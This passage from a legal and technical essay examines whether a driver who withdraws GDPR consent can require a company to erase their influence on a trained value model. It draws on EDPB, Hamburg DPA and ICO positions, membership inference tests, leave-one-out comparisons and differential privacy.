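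Most of these reasons concern the future. Bodily intrusion ends when participation ends, and in P's case there was hardly any. Uncertainty lasts longer, since P agreed to a study of pedestrian crossings and may not have expected the company to use the data three years later to build software for a cheaper car. That is a good reason to give P a say over new uses of the data, but it doesn't show that the company has to change the model it already has.

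Public trust could justify a broader right to withdraw, because people may be less willing to volunteer if their choices go on shaping products after they have left. But their trust depends largely on what they were told, so a study that openly warned them that trained models would stay in use might keep it without removing anything. *The ethical aspects of exposome research*, a review of research on people's lifetime environmental exposures, reports the argument that scientists must be honest about how far they can destroy samples and data on request. Maintaining public trust is at least as strong a reason for this honesty as it is for erasure.

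Biobanks are a closer comparison than drug trials, because donors have nothing more to do once they have given a sample. Stefan Eriksson and Gert Helgesson argue in *Potential harms, anonymization, and the right to withdraw consent to biobank research* (2005) that the right to withdraw from biobank research should not be unconditional, and that a person's reasons for withdrawing should count. Holm's *Withdrawing from Research* (2011) also reconsiders the right for biobanks.

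Some limits on withdrawal in biobanking are purely practical. *Sharing and Safeguarding Pediatric Data* notes that nobody can retrieve data that other researchers have already used in publications, and that nobody can withdraw anonymised data because it is no longer linked to the participant. *The ethical aspects of exposome research* mentions an argument that large international projects can refuse withdrawals because they can't keep track of the data. Similarly, the French regulator CNIL says in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* that a controller need not keep identifiers just so that people can withdraw later, if those people were properly informed and agreed.

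These limits don't apply straightforwardly to a value model. Authors no longer control an article once it is published, but the company still holds its model and probably updates it regularly. Changing the model may be expensive, but that expense needs to be weighed against whatever P has at stake.

The moral case for changing the existing model is strongest when the participant objects to what the model does. Suppose P withdraws because the company has started selling its software for military vehicles, and P doesn't want to have helped. Deleting the log would not meet that objection. On an approach like Eriksson and Helgesson's, a serious reason of this kind would count for more than a change of mood. Anyone can object to military use, but P can also object that the company is using P's own choices for it. How much weight that further complaint carries depends on how much P's choices still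 influence the model.

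## Deciding whether the trained model contains the participant's personal data

P's claim on the value model depends on whether the model contains personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if the controller or anyone else could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used.

### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

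In September 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside this definition. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that it does not. Models designed to provide information about people in their training data, such as a voice model that imitates one speaker, can't be anonymous. Other models may still have personal data "absorbed" in their parameters that someone can recover. Regulators therefore have to judge each model separately.

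A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract a participant's personal data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, so a value model would fail if it exposed P's personal data but not that of the other 999 drivers.

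To judge how likely it is that someone could extract the participant's data from the model, the EDPB tells regulators to consider how unusual the records are, who has access to the model, what other information those people have or could get, and how much time and money extraction would take. A public model may need tougher testing than one that only employees can use. But regulators should also consider direct access to the model and accidental disclosure, so a company can't rely entirely on keeping the weights private.

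Other information can make it possible to work out a participant's behaviour from the model. Suppose the value model stores 0.85 for hand-control drivers, rounded to two decimal places. Converted back into a rate, this means that the ten drivers gave way in 700 or 701 of their 1,000 choices. Anyone who knows that the other nine gave way 680 times can subtract and find that P gave way 20 or 21 times. The company could do this even after erasing P's log, because it still has the other nine drivers' records.

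The same subtraction fails for drivers in general, even though the stored number is also 0.85. That number fits any total from about 69,950 to 70,160 out of 100,000. Even someone who knew that the other 999 drivers gave way 69,980 times would learn nothing about P, who could have given way any number of times from 0 to 100.

### Hamburg's opposing view

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that large language models store no personal data, and that nobody can therefore demand erasure from the model itself. People can still exercise their rights over what users type into a chatbot and what it outputs, and developers still need a legal basis for training.

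The argument starts from the way these models break text into fragments called tokens, so that the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts numbers that reflect how tokens tend to follow one another. For example, "ller" often comes after "Mü", which is a fact about German rather than about a woman called Mia Müller. The Hamburg DPA contrasts tokens with the identifiers that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which point to a particular person or thing. It also rejects a comparison with encryption, since no key turns a model back into its complete training text.

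Researchers have nevertheless got language models to reproduce training data, including personal details. The Hamburg DPA doubts that this shows a model contains personal data in the legal sense. A match could be a coincidence, and checking it requires the training data, which outsiders rarely have. Means of identification also don't count legally if they are illegal or take disproportionate effort. One research team put the cost of its attack at $200, but the Hamburg DPA says this covered only the queries, not the expertise, working time or comparison with nine terabytes of text. Denmark's authority had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

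The EDPB takes a broader view, under which information can relate to a person even if it is encoded so that only software can read it, and even if the output is inaccurate. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), also accepts that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that larger models memorise more personal data, which makes a single answer for all models harder to defend.

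*Language models with and without personal data*, by the law firm VISCHER, takes an intermediate position. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, and requires deciding for each application whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt. On this approach, whether a model contains personal data depends on how people use it as well as on its weights.

The Hamburg DPA's argument is weaker for value models, which its paper doesn't discuss. A model that scores driving decisions may not use tokens. If it stores a separate number for each driver, that number points to a particular person, which is the kind of link the Hamburg DPA finds missing in a language model. The argument about effort is also weaker, because the company already has the training data and full access to the weights, so it can look for P's data far more easily than an outsider could.

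### The British regulator's three checks

The Information Commission's Office (ICO), called the Information Commissioner's Office until the end of September 2026, enforces Britain's version of the GDPR. Some developers had told the ICO that their models don't "store" personal data. The ICO replied in *Tackling misconceptions* that it had recognised in its guidance since 2020 that AI models can contain personal data.

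The ICO set out its position more fully on 8 October 2026, after scrutinising ten developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Its report is titled *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*. The law firm Hunton says the ICO's view is that data protection law may apply to a model if personal data is embedded in it in a way that could permit singling out, linkability or extraction.

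Singling out means using the model to isolate one person's records or to distinguish that person across records. A value stored for P alone would allow this even without P's name. Linkability means identifying someone by combining pieces of information. For example, someone might learn from the model that one driver who uses hand controls rarely gives way, and from a local newspaper that P took part in the study and drives with hand controls. Extraction means recovering training data from the model, as in the subtraction above.

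Each model still needs its own assessment, which considers its technical features and safeguards. *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm TLT, reports the ICO's position that embeddings can still be personal data if the training data was. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent something, and some value models have one for each user. TLT expects the ICO to apply the same standards to any organisation that trains AI on personal data.

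Hunton reports that the ICO doesn't let developers use technical complexity to justify breaking the law, and according to TLT, the ICO was concerned about developers that refused all requests. But the ICO also acknowledges that current training methods make compliance technically difficult, and it has raised the problem with the government. It is monitoring how mature machine unlearning methods are. A British controller that receives P's letter must therefore assess its own model, even though the ICO hasn't yet endorsed a method for removing the data.

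### When identifiability depends on who holds the data

Suppose the company replaces P's name with a code, keeps the key, and sends the value model to a university that doesn't have the key. Under the Court of Justice's September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, the model may contain personal data for the company but not for the university.

The case arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the key that linked the codes to the names. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte might receive their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, upheld their complaint.

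The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. It also held that coded data isn't automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same data may therefore be personal for the organisation that controls it but not for an independent recipient with no means reasonably likely to identify anyone. However, the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the original controller can identify them when it collects the data. The SRB therefore had that duty even though Deloitte didn't know the names.

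P's request goes to the company, so the university's lack of knowledge isn't a reason for the company to refuse it. Deleting the key wouldn't necessarily make P's stored value anonymous either. Only ten drivers in the study used hand controls, so employees might recognise P from the value itself or work out whose it is by elimination.

### The proposed change to the definition

The European Commission wanted to write this relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. According to the IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, the EDPB and EDPS objected that a definition should state what personal data is, rather than what it isn't.

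Member states removed the new definition from a draft in February 2026. By May, its substance remained only in a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide interpretation but isn't binding as an article is (Barczentewicz, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*). Barczentewicz, who supports the Commission's version, welcomed the recital's reference to an organisation's actual capabilities but wanted it in the binding text.

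According to Lewis Silkin, the position that the member states agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the current definition of personal data and adds a new Article 25a on when coded data is personal. The firm sees this as reflecting *EDPS v SRB*. The privacy group noyb believes the change would regularly put identifiers such as user IDs and IP addresses outside the GDPR, and would largely let companies decide for themselves whether their data is personal, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). The two accounts could both be right, since a new article can narrow the law's reach without changing the definition.

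None of this is law yet. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. According to a summary of Barczentewicz's *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, negotiations are expected to run into 2027. Until the law changes, a company should apply the existing definition. Even the Commission's version would probably have made little difference to P, because the company knows who P is.

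Two other parts of the package could matter more. The May text had a rule for sensitive data that ends up in AI training incidentally. Developers would have to erase the data once they found it, but if erasure was impossible or clearly disproportionate, for instance because a model had memorised the data, they could protect it against further use and disclosure instead. The driving company recorded P's hand controls deliberately, so it would struggle to call that data incidental. noyb reads the October text as generally allowing companies to process personal data for AI without consent. Participants in a future study might then have no consent to withdraw, and would have to object instead.

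### Evidence that preference data leaves a trace

Membership inference estimates whether a model was trained on a given record. It relies on models tending to fit their training data better than similar data they weren't trained on. The tester measures how well the model fits the record and compares this with how well a model trained without the record would fit it. If the fit is unusually good, the record was probably in the training data.

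Regulators disagree about what successful membership inference proves. The Hamburg DPA sets it aside because it shows only that a model's developers probably used certain data, not that the model stores the data. The EDPB lists it both as a way of inferring information from a model and as an attack that developers should test for. The EDPB's position is stronger where taking part in the training itself reveals something about a person. If someone can tell from the hand-control part of the model that P took part, they learn that P drives with hand controls, and probably something about P's health.

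Researchers have tested this on human preferences as well as on ordinary text. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024), Feng, Kasa and colleagues attacked language models tuned on people's choices between two responses. Their method compares a response's probability under the tuned model with its probability under a reference model. Models tuned by direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the choices themselves, were more vulnerable than models tuned through a separate reward model, as in the RLHF process described earlier.

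Pappu, Porter and colleagues reached a compatible result the same year in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, which examined whether code-completion models reproduce their training examples. A model was much less likely to memorise examples used only to train the reward model or in the reinforcement learning that followed than examples used to fine-tune it directly. But examples memorised in an earlier fine-tuning stage mostly stayed memorised afterwards.

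These results suggest that, in the driving study, the cars' software is less likely to contain P's choices than the value model, which trained on them directly. The results don't show that the value model is safe, because both teams attacked the text-producing models at the end of the chain, whereas the company still has the reward model from the middle.

### Which participants are most exposed

Unusual participants are easier to detect because the model has to change more to fit them. A driver who gives way 70% of the time behaves like the other participants, so a model trained without that driver's data would predict that driver's choices almost as well. A model trained without P's data would predict P's choices badly, so if the company's model predicts them well, it most likely trained on them. The EDPB accordingly lists the uniqueness of records among the characteristics that affect how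 easily someone can be identified.

Testing a single entry at a time can badly understate the risk to someone who contributed a hundred. Suppose that each choice P contributed shifts a tester's score by a tenth of the standard deviation among people who weren't in the study. If the tester accepts wrongly flagging 5% of non-participants, testing a single choice would identify about 6% of participants, hardly better than guessing. Combining 100 independent choices increases the shift to a full standard deviation, and the test then identifies about 26%. One driver's choices aren't completely independent, so the real gain from combining them would be smaller.

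Per-user parameters raise the risk most directly. If the company lets the model learn a personal value for each driver, P's would be about −1.39, which the choice formula converts back into a 20% rate of giving way, with no attack needed. A chatbot's reward model would instead have an embedding for each user, which is harder to read but can still be linked to one person. Parameters for small groups, such as the hand-control number, come close to being per-user parameters.

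Whether a model contains personal data also depends on its size. A single number fitted to 100,000 choices can hold little detail about any one driver, but a reward model with billions of parameters can hold a lot. The EDPB suggests that controllers document the ratio of training data to parameters and analyse its effect.

### Testing the model

The company should first check the model's structure for a parameter that belongs to P alone, which may be enough to decide the question without further tests. If there is none, the company can try to recover P's data with progressively more difficult methods.

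| Test | What the company does | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the parameters | Looks for values tied to one driver or a small group | Information spread across many weights |
| Reconstruct the data | Gives testers the weights and the other drivers' records, and asks them to estimate P's choices | A better method, or testers who know more |
| Query the model | Enters situations from P's log and checks whether the scores match P's unusual choices | Queries that nobody tried, and direct access to the weights |
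| Infer membership | Trains comparison models with and without P, and checks which of them the real model resembles | Attacks that use other signals |

Most of these tests need P's log, so the company should run them before it erases the entries. It should do this promptly, since the GDPR normally gives controllers one month to respond to a request. The company should run the membership test on all of P's records together and report P's result separately, because the average result can look harmless even if the test works on 1% of drivers, and P may be one of them.

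The company is also better placed than P to interpret a positive result. In the 2024 paper *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that an outsider can't know how often a test would raise a false alarm, because measuring this requires versions of the model trained without the data. The company can train such versions and run the same test on them. If the original model's result stands out from theirs, the company has good evidence that the model still contains information about P.

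A negative result is harder to interpret. According to the EDPB, passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. If 100 randomly chosen queries reveal nothing, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That limit doesn't apply to a determined attacker, who wouldn't choose queries at random. Output filters can also stop queries from revealing data that is still in the weights.

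The company therefore needs to keep a record of who tested the model, when, how and with what results, along with its reasons for expecting the model to resist attack. If a regulator can't confirm from this record that the company took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may find that the company failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data. Differential privacy can provide stronger assurance by setting a mathematical limit on how much one participant's data can change the result of training, but the company has to build it in before training the model.

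None of these tests measures aggregate influence, so even a thorough set of negative results wouldn't show that P's choices had no effect on the model.

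## Deciding whether influence on shared values is retained personal data

Suppose the company tests its value model and finds that no parameter belongs to P alone and that testers can't recover any of P's choices. For the hand-control rate, suppose also that nobody still has the other nine drivers' totals, which would allow the subtraction described earlier. The learned values could still differ from what they would have been if P had never taken part. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether this aggregate influence is personal data that the company has kept.

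### How far each value moves without P

The company can measure P's influence with a leave-one-out comparison. It removes P's 100 choices, 20 of which were to give way, and recalculates both rates.

| Learned value | With P | Without P | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for all 1,000 drivers | 70,000 / 100,000 = 70% | 69,980 / 99,900 = 70.05% | 0.05 percentage points |
| Rate for the ten hand-control drivers | 700 / 1,000 = 70% | 680 / 900 = 75.6% | 5.6 percentage points |

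P's departure moves the hand-control rate about 111 times as far. When everyone contributes the same number of choices, removing one person from a group of n changes the group's rate by

(group's rate − person's own rate) / (n − 1)

P's rate of 20% is 50 points below both group rates. Dividing those 50 points by 999 gives 0.05 points, and dividing them by 9 gives 5.6.

The model stores the rate as a gap in value, which for drivers in general is 0.847 with P and 0.850 without. If the company rounds to two decimal places, it stores 0.85 either way, so retraining without P would not change the stored number. Retraining would, however, raise the hand-control gap from 0.85 to 1.13, and brakes trained on it would favour giving way more strongly.

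The comparison is harder to make for a large network. In *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, a report that the EDPB commissioned, Shrishak explains that training involves chance, for example in how developers sample and order the data. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce different models. To isolate P's influence, the company would have to train several models with P and several without, then check whether the two sets differ from each other more than the models within each set do.

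### The EDPB's draft test

Whether P has a legal claim on these numbers depends on whether they are information relating to P. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) address this question in detail, but they are a consultation draft. The EDPB invited comments until 30 October 2026, and Lewis Silkin still called the guidelines a draft on 10 November. A controller should check for a final version before relying on the wording below.

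Under paragraph 16, information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. It relates through content if it describes the person, as a medical record does. It relates through purpose if somebody uses it, or is likely to use it, to evaluate or influence the person. The EDPB's example is a car's service record that an employer could use to judge a mechanic's productivity. Information relates through effect if it is mainly about something else, but using it could affect the person's rights and interests. A taxi firm might collect its cars' locations to plan better routes, but also be able to see from them when each driver takes a break. A link through effect requires a concrete possibility that someone will treat the person differently from other people.

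The EDPB doesn't exempt averages, because techniques such as subtraction can reveal information about one person from them.

The person must also be identifiable. The EDPB tests this with three criteria: nobody can isolate one person's record in the data, link it to other data about the same person, or draw certain inferences from it. Data that meets all three is safely anonymous, while data that fails any of them needs further analysis, which may still show that it is anonymous. A single rate contains no separate records, so the inference criterion matters most for P.

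An inference supports treating the data as personal only if it is both specific and meaningful. It is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data being tested, and be impossible to obtain from general knowledge or data about the whole population.

The EDPB illustrates this with the statement "Green is a popular colour". A reader might infer from it that a man called Connor likes green. That inference is personal data because it concerns Connor. The statement itself is still anonymous, because the inference is based on what people in general like and not on anything Connor did.

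Real cases are rarely so obvious, so paragraph 71 gives three ways to find out whether an inference relies on somebody's data. Ideally, the controller traces how the inference works. If the process is too opaque to trace, the controller can produce the result with and without the person's records and check whether only the first version allows the inference. If the original data no longer exists, the controller can argue that general knowledge or information about the population would have supported the same inference.

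The second method is a leave-one-out comparison, which footnote 43 explains using an imaginary John Smith. D is the original data, D′ is a copy without Smith's records, and A is the process that turns data into a result (training, in the driving study). If an inference about Smith works the same way from A(D′) as from A(D), it doesn't come from his data.

This test concerns what someone could infer about Smith, so A(D) and A(D′) need not be identical. They could differ in many small ways without changing what anyone could work out about him. Under the EDPB's draft test, then, influence alone isn't enough to make a model personal data.

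A company that deletes its whole training set before making the comparison can no longer make it and has to argue from general knowledge instead. It would do better to make the comparison and record the result before deleting the data.

### Applying the test to the two rates

Someone who knows only the overall rate would guess that P gives way about 70% of the time. If the model had been trained without P, they would guess 70.05%. The guess is specific because it concerns P, but it isn't meaningful, because it comes from how drivers in general behave. P is in the same position as Connor. The guess is also badly wrong, since P gave way only 20% of the time. The company has good grounds for treating the overall rate as anonymous.

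The guess for the hand-control rate is 70% with P's data and 75.6% without it. The EDPB's draft is clearest about inferences that are possible only with the person's records and those that work just as well without them. P's case lies in between, because both versions allow a guess but give different figures. Footnote 44, which concerns cases where the original data is gone, requires a "significantly different" belief about the person, one that an action could depend on. Neither footnote sets a percentage. A difference of 5.6 points might change a price but is unlikely to change a road-safety leaflet.

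The company has a reasonable argument that the hand-control rate isn't P's personal data. The EDPB expects a technique for identifying people to be accurate enough that someone could use its results to tell them apart and treat them differently. Including P's choices moves the guess from 75.6% to 70%, when the true figure is 20%, so nobody learns much about P from the rate.

The argument for P starts from the EDPB's definition of the population at large as a large group that researchers describe by extrapolating from a sample, with no remaining connection to the individuals in it. The 1,000 drivers can plausibly represent drivers in general. But when one driver out of ten shifts the result by 5.6 points, it is hard to maintain that the result has no connection to that driver. The company can't rely on the fact that the other nine also shaped the number, because the EDPB accepts that the same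 information can relate to more than one person.

The cautious course is for the company to treat the hand-control rate as containing P's personal data. If that is wrong, the company has corrected one number unnecessarily, whereas wrongly treating the rate as anonymous would mean it had continued to process personal data after P withdrew consent.

The company must also consider what someone who knows that P took part could infer from the rate, not only how far P's data moves it. Suppose none of the ten hand-control drivers had ever given way. The rate would be 0% with or without P, so P would have had no influence on it, but anyone who knew that P was one of the ten would know that P never gave way. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which a manager learns that the whole team answered a survey about the company's culture and that nobody gave a score above 3. The manager then knows that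 every member of the team is critical, although the results are only totals.

A further difficulty is that both rates sit in one value model. The EDPB holds that a controller should treat all of a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data as containing personal data, unless it handles the parts separately. If the company stores the hand-control value as a separate parameter, it can correct that value and leave the rest alone. If a network spreads both values across millions of weights, the company may be unable to correct one without changing the other.

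### When the company uses the model on P

So far nobody has used the model to decide anything about P. Suppose the company starts selling car insurance and offers hand-control drivers a discount if their group gives way at least 75% of the time. P applies but doesn't get the discount, because the stored rate is 70%. If P's own choices had been left out, the rate would have been 75.6% and P would have qualified.

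This makes it much harder to argue that the hand-control rate is anonymous. The company uses it to evaluate an identified customer, which is a link of purpose, and the result costs P money, which is a link of effect. The inference is specific, and it is also meaningful because P's own records changed the outcome and data about other hand-control drivers would have produced a different one.

Suppose that Q, another hand-control driver who never took part in the study, applies for the same insurance and also misses out. In a similar EDPB example, a bank's old loan records show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and the bank applies this pattern to a new applicant who was never in those records. The conclusion about the applicant is personal data, but it isn't a meaningful inference in the EDPB's sense, so the old records can still be anonymous. Q can likewise challenge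 the insurance decision but can't claim the learned rate as Q's own data, even though the same 70% can be P's personal data.

If the insurer used the overall rate instead, P would be in Q's position. P might still lose a discount because the overall rate was low, but P would lose the same discount without having joined the study. P's complaint would be about how the company treats its customers, and erasing P's influence wouldn't change the price.

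The braking software brakes for every pedestrian on the same terms, regardless of who once supplied data. P may dislike how it behaves, but the company isn't using it to treat P differently from anyone else, so the link of effect is missing.

Removing P's influence would get P the insurance discount, but it doesn't always leave P better off. If P gave way so rarely because hand controls make late stops risky, P's 80 refusals were the company's strongest evidence of that risk. A model trained on the other nine would predict more stops from hand-control drivers than before, and would be less accurate about P.

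### Differential privacy and facts about a population

Computer scientists had been using a version of the same comparison long before the EDPB's draft, to define differential privacy. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one participant's data. M is differentially private, with parameter ε (epsilon), if for every such pair and every set S of possible results

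Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) is in S]

If ε is 0, the two probabilities must be equal, and the model can't learn anything from anyone. If ε is 1, any result can be at most about 2.7 times as likely with P's data as without it, or the other way round. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser form of this comparison, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side so that the limit can occasionally fail.

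An exact average gives no such protection, however large ε is. A hand-control rate of exactly 70% is certain if P is in the data and impossible if P is not. To get the guarantee, the company has to add random noise, commonly from the Laplace distribution, which usually produces values close to zero and occasionally much larger ones. The noise's scale, which is also its average size, must be at least the largest change one person could make to the result, divided by ε.

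One driver can change a rate based on n drivers by at most 1/n. With ε at 1, noise of scale 0.001 is therefore enough for the 1,000 drivers, while the ten hand-control drivers need noise of scale 0.1. The published rate for the 1,000 drivers would typically be wrong by a tenth of a percentage point, which the company would never notice. The rate for the ten drivers would typically be wrong by ten points, and a true rate of 70% would have a 37% chance of coming out below 60% or above 80%. The guarantee therefore reduces accuracy most where P had the most influence, and leaves the rate for the ten drivers close to useless.

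Noise does solve the problem of the ten drivers who all behaved alike. If the company published a rate near zero with noise of this size, nobody could be sure what any one driver had done.

Cynthia Dwork, one of the computer scientists who introduced differential privacy in 2006, argues that learning a fact about a population doesn't breach the privacy of its members. One of her examples is a study showing that smoking causes cancer, which may lead an insurer to raise the premium of a man it knows smokes. The study has made him worse off, but it hasn't leaked anything about him, because it would have found the same link if he hadn't taken part.

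Her argument and footnote 43 both compare a world with the person's data to a world without it. Differential privacy is more demanding in one way, because its limit has to hold for every possible participant and every possible result, before anyone has seen the data, whereas the EDPB's method applies to one inference about one person.

The argument fits the overall rate well, but not the hand-control rate, because "hand-control drivers give way 70% of the time" is true only if P is one of them. Ten people are too few for that rate to count as a fact about a population. The argument also shows only that the study didn't violate the smoker's privacy. He may still have another complaint, such as that the researchers are still using his records after he asked them to stop.

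### The case for deleting influence anyway

The legal scholar Tiffany Li calls the lasting imprint that training data leaves on a model an "algorithmic shadow". The corresponding remedy, "algorithmic destruction", targets the model.

The strongest version of this argument is that erasing the log takes nothing of value from the company. By the time P writes, the company has already learned what it wanted from the 100 choices, and it goes on earning money from what it learned. If erasure covers only the log, any company can get around it by training quickly, and the people who take longest to change their minds get the least protection.

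However, the word "shadow" suggests an outline that someone could recognise, and P is not recognisable in the overall rate. The company would have stored a learned value of 0.85 even without P's data. The metaphor suits the hand-control value better, because leaving out P's data would visibly change that number.

Shrishak reaches a similar conclusion from the technical side. His report treats the right to erasure as covering both the personal data used in training and the influence of that data on the trained model. He doesn't accept differential privacy as a complete answer, because it makes each person's contribution small but not zero. The contribution could hardly be zero if the model is to learn from the data.

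An advantage of this position is that nobody has to decide how small an influence must be before the company can ignore it. If the company may ignore negligible influence, it can truthfully tell each of its 1,000 drivers that their own contribution was negligible, even though it built the model entirely from their choices. A rule that protects none of the drivers individually is then at least suspicious, and more so if many of them leave together.

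Shrishak's argument starts from memorisation, though. He describes trained models as compressed versions of their training data and infers that erasure has to reverse the memorisation. If the company's model has memorised nothing about P, that reason doesn't apply, and he gives no other reason to remove the influence that remains. His practical advice is also less strict than his principle. For models trained with differential privacy, he suggests deleting the person's data on request but keeping the model until enough requests have accumulated to retire and retrain it. The report dates from March 2024, before the EDPB's opinion on AI models, and carries a notice that its views are the author's own.

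The wording of the GDPR is a further obstacle, because Article 17 gives people a right to have personal data erased but doesn't mention the data's effects. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) propose a standard that does cover effects, and acknowledge that it goes further than the GDPR. On their reading, the law requires a company to delete the data but not what it derived from the data. They see a problem with this, since a derived result may encode most of the original data, sometimes by accident.

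### Whether erasure protects secrecy or control

Garg and colleagues call their approach "leave no trace". They compare two worlds. In one, P shares data with the company and later asks for its deletion. In the other, P never contacts the company. After the deletion, the company's memory and everything outsiders have seen must look almost the same in both worlds.

If the company stores its overall rate exactly, it fails this standard, because the rate is 70% in one world and 70.05% in the other. If it rounds the gap to 0.85, the two worlds match in P's case, but rounding doesn't guarantee a match in general, since a different driver's data could change the rounded value. The hand-control value fails either way.

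Under the condition about outsiders, the two worlds already differ if anyone else sees P's data, and no later deletion can make them match. A company that meets the standard must therefore keep P's data confidential from the start, even if P never asks for deletion. Cohen and colleagues object that this rules out some ordinary services, such as public bulletin boards, where people post messages for others to read but still want to be able to delete them later.

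Cohen and colleagues propose a definition based on control instead. The company can use a person's data freely until the person asks for deletion. After that, the company's internal state and future behaviour must not depend on the data, except to the extent that it has already affected other people. For example, if Alice posts on a bulletin board and Bob copies her post there before she deletes it, the board may keep Bob's copy but must remove her original.

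Their formal test takes the messages that everyone else actually sent the company and feeds them to a copy of the company that never dealt with Alice. To pass, the copy must have a plausible way to reach the real company's state. Random choices, such as the noise in a training run, can explain how it gets there, as long as they look like choices the company would ordinarily make.

Control explains P's position better than secrecy does. P may object strongly to the company using P's driving choices in military vehicles, as in the earlier example, even if P doesn't mind who knows how often P stops for pedestrians. If erasure protects control, P can still object that the company is acting on something P has taken back, even once nobody can recover anything about P. P would have no claim at that point if erasure protected only secrets. Consent under the GDPR protects control, because P can withdraw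 it without giving a reason or showing that anyone is likely to find anything out.

Even so, control doesn't require the company to remove every influence. Cohen and colleagues argue that if one person has almost no effect on a result, there is nothing to undo. A company that trains with differential privacy and then deletes its dataset meets their definition even if it ignores every later request to change the model. In another example, a public phone directory also reports how many people have used it. When somebody leaves, the directory must drop their listing, but it can keep the count unchanged if it calculated it with a strict form of differential privacy.

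They think this fits laws like the GDPR, which don't apply to anonymous information, though they accept that nobody has settled whether differentially private results are personal data. They also report that other researchers reject any definition under which a company can do nothing and declare the data unlearned. Like the dispute with Shrishak, this one is about whether a very small influence counts as none.

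Cohen and colleagues make an exception for data that a company collected without proper consent. A regulator might reasonably want the company to keep no benefit from such data, however little each person contributed. They cite a 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum, in which the US Federal Trade Commission first imposed this kind of remedy. P's consent was valid until P withdrew it, so the exception wouldn't help P unless the original consent form was defective, for example because it never mentioned training.

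Godin and Lamontagne (2022) argue in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* that complying with a deletion request is separate from privacy. They offer a third definition, which does not require that outsiders learn nothing. As Cohen and colleagues read it, a company may keep any information about a person that other people have already seen. The company could then avoid deletion by publishing its hand-control rate, or its whole value model, and claiming it had nothing left to delete. Under deletion as control, publication does not change what the company owes P. Others may keep their copies, but the company has to stop relying on its own.

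In the driving study, the size of the group matters more than the choice between secrecy and control. Because the overall value is rounded to 0.85, the company has nothing to correct after P withdraws, whether erasure protects secrecy or control. The hand-control value needs correcting if erasure protects control, even when nobody can recover P's choices from it. If erasure protects only secrecy, the company can keep that value as long as nobody can learn anything about P from it.

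### The comparison with a vote already counted

A company that wants to keep its model might compare P's choices to votes. Each driver in effect voted on how cars should behave at crossings, and the company counted the votes. People who change their minds after an election can't take their votes back, and no one thinks the final tally is each voter's personal data, although they all helped produce it.

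The comparison with voting works well when the electorate is large. One vote almost never changes the result, nobody can work out from the total how a particular person voted, and everyone else also has an interest in the result. The same is true of the rate for 1,000 drivers.

The argument holds up much less well in a committee of ten, where one vote often decides the matter. If nine members tell each other how they voted, they can also work out how the tenth voted. The hand-control rate is like a committee vote, so comparing it to a general election hides what P is worried about.

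Elections also have two reasons for refusing withdrawals, and neither applies to the company. First, a secret ballot cuts the link between voters and their papers, so officials couldn't find a particular person's vote. The company still has P's 100 choices under P's name or code when the letter arrives, and can subtract them in seconds. Second, an election has to be final. If people could withdraw their votes once they knew the result, the losing side would organise withdrawals until the result changed. A company can refit its value model whenever it likes without removing anyone from office.

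People also take part on different terms. Voters know they are deciding for everyone and that the decision will bind them. P agreed to let the company record some driving, under a law that promised P could withdraw at any time. If the company wanted P's choices to be as irrevocable as a vote, it should not have chosen consent as its legal basis.

The comparison with an election holds only for timing. Nobody reruns an election because one voter regrets their choice, and the winners stay in office until the next one. Similarly, the company doesn't have to recall cars it sold before P wrote, and Article 7(3) leaves its earlier processing lawful. It could also reasonably keep using the overall rate until it next trains, then count again without P, which is close to Shrishak's idea of retiring models on a schedule. But elected officials have to face another election, whereas a company that only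 ever fine-tunes its old weights never counts again, so it can't rely on the first count to defend those weights indefinitely.

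## Tracing the participant's data and retraining without it

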